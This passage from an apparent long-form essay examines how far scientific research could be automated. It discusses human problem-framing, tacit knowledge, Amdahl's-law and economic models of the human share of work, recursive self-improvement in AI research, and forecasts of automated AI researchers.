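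In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a five-fold symmetry that theory ruled out for periodic crystals. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical model would have discarded the observation because it contradicted the training data. That may be right, but people also find such results hard to interpret. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and Shechtman didn't receive his Nobel Prize until 29 years after the observation.

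EurekaBench also shows that feedback can't be the whole explanation. Its simulators let agents run repeated experiments within four hours, but the agents still missed most of the insights. Quick results don't help much if an agent doesn't run the informative experiment, or if it ignores the evidence it has gathered, as Ríos-García and colleagues often observed.

### What laboratories don't publish

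Some of what people contribute comes from knowledge that never reaches the literature. Experienced chemists know which published recipes need an undocumented adjustment and which reagents vary between suppliers. Bisht and colleagues add that, in the search for solid electrolytes, several groups may have tested a family of materials and dropped it without publishing their negative results. A model trained on papers would have no data on those failures, so a person who knows about them has to exclude the family when setting up the task.

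They also think that training on successful conclusions makes models bad at giving up a hypothesis. They cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models could extend known results in simulated research but consistently failed to notice when an anomaly should have made them abandon an earlier idea. The models did have this weakness, but it could have other causes, such as training that rewards confident answers.

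The best evidence that unpublished failures matter is a 2016 experiment on vanadium selenites by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a model trained on such failures beat experienced chemists. The result also suggests that the gap need not last, because the chemists' advantage had come partly from access to old notebooks. A robot laboratory can record its failures automatically, and the one at Chalmers has already used such records to set aside a hypothesis.

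Tacit skill looks harder to transfer. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people can't put all of it into words, so a chemist may see that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to explain how. This limits what a model can learn from written explanations, but a model can also learn from examples. Chollet, though not enthusiastic about that approach, considers it far more practical than rules for capturing concepts that people hold only implicitly. Somebody would still have to record and label enough curves, including bad ones.

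Tacit knowledge is easy to overrate. Gemini's first round of reactions failed because two ingredients were incompatible, and the chemists who had reviewed the plan hadn't foreseen the problem either.

### Problems that suit the tools

People have often framed the problems because they never asked machines to frame them. They also tended to choose problems that machines were likely to solve. Bisht and colleagues relate this to the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures whatever is easy to measure and treats everything else as unimportant. AI methods need numerical scores and usually a lot of data, so a researcher with a powerful model looks for a question that has both.

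The main evidence is a study of 41.3 million research papers by Hao and colleagues (2026). According to Bisht and colleagues' summary of the study, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement by scientists with one another's work. These differences may partly reflect who adopts AI, since productive scientists in fields with plenty of data had the most reason to start early. The narrowing of topics is modest, but it is striking that the range did not broaden at all when output rose so much.

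Human scientists made these choices, so keeping people in charge of the question doesn't guarantee that they will pick the most important one. King thinks people are better than machines at recognising questions that are important rather than merely tractable, but a tool that rewards tractable questions may lead them to use that ability less. Handing the choice to AI agents could narrow research further, because different companies' models produce such similar hypotheses.

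The study also affects how much the seven cases can show. If people mostly bring AI the problems that are easiest to specify, we would see many successes on problems people framed, whether or not machines could have framed them. The experiments at Purdue and on alphaXiv are more informative because people deliberately left out part of the framing.

### Deciding what is worth knowing

A machine that chose its own questions would need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, point out that nobody has turned scientific interest into something a computer can reliably maximise. In Krenn's SciMuse project, more than a hundred research group leaders rated ideas generated by AI. The researchers now have over 4,000 rated ideas but still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

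There are formulas for surprise, which is a related notion. If a model gave an observation the probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p. A particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a surprisal of 100 bits, but no scientist would care about it. Bayesian surprise is more sensible, as it measures how much an observation changes one's beliefs:

surprise = the sum, over all hypotheses, of new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability).

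The 100 tosses score zero for someone already certain that the coin is fair. But the formula doesn't account for importance, so learning which of two equally likely theories of gravity is correct scores 1 bit, the same as learning whether a single coin landed heads or tails.

Rough substitutes can still work in a limited setting. Krenn and Champion describe game-playing agents that are rewarded for trying actions whose results they can't predict, and that learn to play many games without using the score. A model could also learn to imitate scientists' judgements about what is interesting, even if no one can explain those judgements, much as Robin's judge learned from experts' choices between drugs. So the lack of a definition is probably not a permanent obstacle.

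Unlike the others, the argument from values does not depend on the limits of machines. Laboratory time and public money are limited, so spending them on a rare childhood disease leaves less for fusion. Better predictions can show what each option would cost and how likely it is to succeed, but they can't settle how much a child's life should count against cheaper electricity, or who should decide. Even choosing between a battery that charges faster and one that is easier to recycle is partly a question of values. People have a claim to make such decisions, however capable machines become, because they pay for the research and live with its results.

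People could delegate the decision to AI. Governments already delegate much of it to committees, and the Purdue researchers let agents spend an $800 monthly budget on whatever looked promising within a field. People would then keep their role only as long as they insisted on it.

Setting priorities is also a much smaller role than people have played in most of the cases. A health ministry that decides to fund malaria research before baldness research has judged whose needs come first, but it hasn't chosen a dataset, an evaluator or the form of an answer. The argument from values doesn't show that a person has to choose those.

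## What this implies for when research could be fully automated

Even if people did nothing except set priorities and approve results, the time they took would limit how fast research could go. Suppose that people keep a share h of the work on a project, measured by how long it used to take, and machines do the rest a times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/a).

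Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors. If a is 100 and people keep 10 per cent of the work, the project goes about 9 times faster. If they keep 2 per cent, it goes about 34 times faster. In the first case, making the machines another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, while halving the human share to 5 per cent would raise it to about 17.

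The formula assumes that people and machines take turns on one project. Someone who works on other projects while the machines run doesn't have to wait for them. If that person does 10 per cent of the work on each project, they could complete ten times as many projects as before, and if they do 2 per cent, fifty times as many. But this helps little when each result determines the next question.

The same law can lead to a pessimistic conclusion. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a biomedical project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. The 5 per cent share is also an example, not a measurement. The difference between this small gain and a 34-fold one comes entirely from the value of h, which nobody seems to have measured for a whole field.

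The human share of the work can also grow as machines improve. At Purdue, agents produced results much faster than people could review them. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention that Terence Tao sees a similar change in mathematics, where the bottleneck is moving from finding arguments to checking them, explaining them and getting other mathematicians to accept them.

### Spreading the setup over many problems

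How much work is left for people also depends on how often they have to set up a system for a new class of problem. In another illustration, a system needs 200 person-days of setup for each problem class. A problem in that class takes 50 person-days by hand, or half a day with the system.

| Problems in the class | Total by hand (person-days) | Total with the system (person-days) | With the system, per problem |
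|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200.5 | 200.5 |
| 5 | 250 | 202.5 | 40.5 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 250 | 2.5 |

The system takes longer than manual work for a single problem, the same time for five, and a twentieth of the time for a hundred. AlphaFold is an extreme case of a large class of problems, with some 200 million proteins sharing one framing, while a one-off experiment is the opposite extreme.

Shortening setup has the same effect as enlarging the class of problems it serves. If setup took two days instead of 200, even a single problem would take only 2.5 person-days. With general-purpose models, setup is already about this short for some problems in mathematics, since people who knew AlphaEvolve well could prepare a new one in a few hours. So people could keep framing every new kind of problem without slowing research much, as long as each framing took little time or served many problems. They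 would be a serious bottleneck in a science that kept moving to new kinds of problem and took months to prepare each one.

### What the economic models add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as "weak links", which means that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For two tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, one version of their formula is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

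If both outputs are 1, Y is ½. If a machine then makes the second output unlimited, Y rises only to 1. With weights h and 1 − h on the two tasks, the formula for Y becomes the speed-up formula.

Jones and Tonetti's estimates for the American economy suggest that moving more tasks to machines matters most. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as they did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. For research, this suggests that reducing h is worth more than increasing a. The estimate is shaky, though, because they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks businesses had automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

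They also simulated future growth, using a model in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. These are preliminary figures about the economy, so they don't give a date for automated research, but they show how a few remaining human tasks can delay most of the benefit for decades.

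Jones (2026) applies the idea to framing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices (a standard calculation) extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That was true of older software, but the agents at Purdue chose many of their own hypotheses, so framing is already becoming less of a weak link in some fields.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, instead multiply a research team's productivity at four stages:

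productivity = α × β × γ × δ.

Here α is the chance of finding a question in a given period, β reflects how well the team searches for ideas, γ is the chance that a test of a proposed design succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. Multiplying these factors allows larger gains than Amdahl's law does, because making δ ten times larger makes the total ten times larger even if people still find questions slowly. But γ is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If one candidate drug in 50 works today, perfect predictions would raise output 50-fold at most.

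In one example, people and machines shared the work of finding a question. Ludwig and Mullainathan used an algorithm to alter mug shots so that a judge would be more likely to release the person before trial. People who viewed the changes said the faces looked better groomed and fuller. Few people would have noticed the pattern of fuller faces without help. The algorithm found the pattern, and people turned it into a testable hypothesis. A model that reads images could probably attempt the description now, leaving people even less of this task.

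Agrawal and colleagues assume that some kinds of scientific judgement will stay hard for AI for about ten years. They don't derive this from their model, so the model isn't evidence that research will need people until 2036.

### Does human effort have to grow with the task?

A stronger claim comes from Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, who treats a task as a series of E decisions. Human effort is then

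H = (ν + v + c + d) × E,

where ν is the share of decisions that are new to the agent. The other three terms cover checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. Better agents reduce the number in brackets, but twice the task still takes twice the human effort unless all four terms fall to zero. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut the effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 without changing this proportionality. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a theoretical analysis with the same conclusion.

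As Liang acknowledges, the result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the simulations don't test it. The work on the zeta function looks like a counterexample. Jarred Sumner's request and "keep going" messages took about the same effort whether Claude wrote one million tokens or 31 million. People checked the proof afterwards, but Lean could do that too. Liang accepts that mathematics may be an exception for this reason.

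The correction term also falls faster than "human effort stays proportional" might suggest. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep at least an 80 per cent chance of no error between checks, a person would have to check every 22 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, a check every 223 steps would be enough. The number of checks still grows with the length of the job, but the more accurate agent needs only about a tenth as many.

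Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if an agent can learn during a task, because fewer decisions would be new to the agent as it went on. Human effort might then grow only logarithmically with the task's size. TTT-Discover already changes its parameters while it works on a problem, but a person must supply the score.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All these models treat the ability of the machines as something given from outside, or let it improve slowly with the economy. It could improve much faster if AI systems made AI research more productive, which would lead to better systems and then to still more productive research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any extra researchers or computing power. In their estimate, it does so when the product of three numbers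 is greater than 1:

1. The first is the return to research, which compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. (Algorithms are more efficient if they reach the same ability with less computing.) Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
2. The second is the increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Nobody has measured this directly.
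3. The third is the effect of better algorithms on that index. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.

The condition is therefore 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. To estimate this effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a rise of about 9 per cent with each of the 16 points. A rise of 15 per cent with each point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

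Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But the return per point seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the gain from the next point.

The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, which the engineers' 9 per cent would exceed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. The calculation helps show what to measure, but it is weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

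The index has risen steadily so far, by about 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so a gap this small is weak evidence of acceleration.

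The other common measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months after Sonnet. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, it considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure has become imprecise just as horizons approach the length of a small research project. A longer horizon also doesn't show that a model can frame problems, because METR supplies the tasks.

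Cunningham and colleagues describe some evidence on judgement too, from Anthropic's comparison of decisions that researchers and Claude made in AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project, but it had also seemed likely to remain a human task.

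### Forecasts with different finishing lines

Predictions about automated research often refer to different events. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an "automated AI researcher". Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI says it would work under human supervision on deep learning and alignment. Cunningham and colleagues quote two other forecasts, one from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and one from a METR study of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

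| Forecast | What would have to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goal | A system does research on AI under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI system can build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Experts, August 2025 | The growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) triples | 20% by 2029 |
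| Superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | 8% by 2029 |
| Jones and Tonetti's fast case | Machines take over the last tasks in the whole economy | Around 2060 |

The rows don't contradict one another. A company could build an automated AI researcher in 2028 and find that progress didn't accelerate because computing power was short. Clark's system could build a successor with known methods and still be unable to choose a worthwhile question in biology. None of the first four events would amount to fully automated research across the sciences.

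OpenAI's goal is also a statement of what the company intends to do. Progress toward it has been mixed so far. In November, OpenAI reported that agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

The same report has better evidence about framing, because OpenAI asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind two models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers responsible for initial training credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own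 idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few recollections from one company, but they concern the part of research that people were expected to keep longest, and the initial-training researchers' answers changed between models released two months apart.

### Automating AI research first

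Research could plausibly become fully automated by two routes. In the first, AI research is automated before other fields and produces systems that can frame problems in them. AI research is a natural place to start because most of its experiments are programs, and the companies involved have money, computers and a strong commercial motive. The agents don't need to understand chemistry to make a model that later learns chemistry more easily.

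Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an agent trying only to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and update their parameters while people use them. Such a model would keep what it learned from one project for the next. It might also pick up a laboratory's unwritten knowledge by working there, as a new student does. If so, the reasons people have been needed to frame each new kind of problem would weaken in many fields at once.

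But the agents might improve only at tasks like those they practise. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, especially where answers are easy to check. AI could then solve old mathematical puzzles while messier fields advanced slowly.

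Even a narrow acceleration might stop early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and agents can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing use by a factor of 100 reduces the total from 100 units to 50.5, and further improvement can save at most 0.5 units more. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

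The failed attempts at the two NeurIPS questions give reason to doubt this route, because the agents went wrong in their research decisions rather than in the engineering. If AI research depends heavily on such decisions, the automated researcher will need to get better at framing problems before it can help other fields frame theirs. The November report suggests that its framing is starting to improve, but only in one part of OpenAI's research.

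### Each field on its own schedule

In the second route, each field becomes automated when its own obstacles are overcome. This fits the record so far quite well. Theoretical fields need little more than papers and a computer, while robot chemistry needed years of investment in equipment before a general-purpose model could use it.

Many obstacles slow biomedical research. Blekhman points out that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and recruiting patients for a study takes years. Researchers must breed mice with the right genes and, for some diseases, wait for the animals to grow old. Ethics reviews and contracts between universities add more months.

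Capable, a San Francisco start-up, shows what it takes to remove some of these delays. It says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six parts does AI drug design. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from the AI. That is mostly fair, but a laboratory this fast would be less useful without a quick supply of good candidates to test.

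Among Blekhman's obstacles, slow biology would limit how much faster research becomes, but it doesn't prevent full automation, because a robot can wait for a mouse to grow old as well as a person can. Grants and ethics approvals could prevent it, because people make those decisions and may want to keep making them. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "automatability" from automation. Machines may become able to do all the work of research at the same cost as people, while regulation or slow adoption keeps people employed in it.

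The two routes could overlap. A better general-purpose model would cut the time needed to frame problems in every field, but each field would still have to build its laboratories and decide which approvals to leave to people. If OpenAI meets its goal in March 2028, AI research and much of mathematics could need very little human framing within a few years. Drug research would take longer, because it would need many more laboratories like Capable's and trials in patients would still take years.
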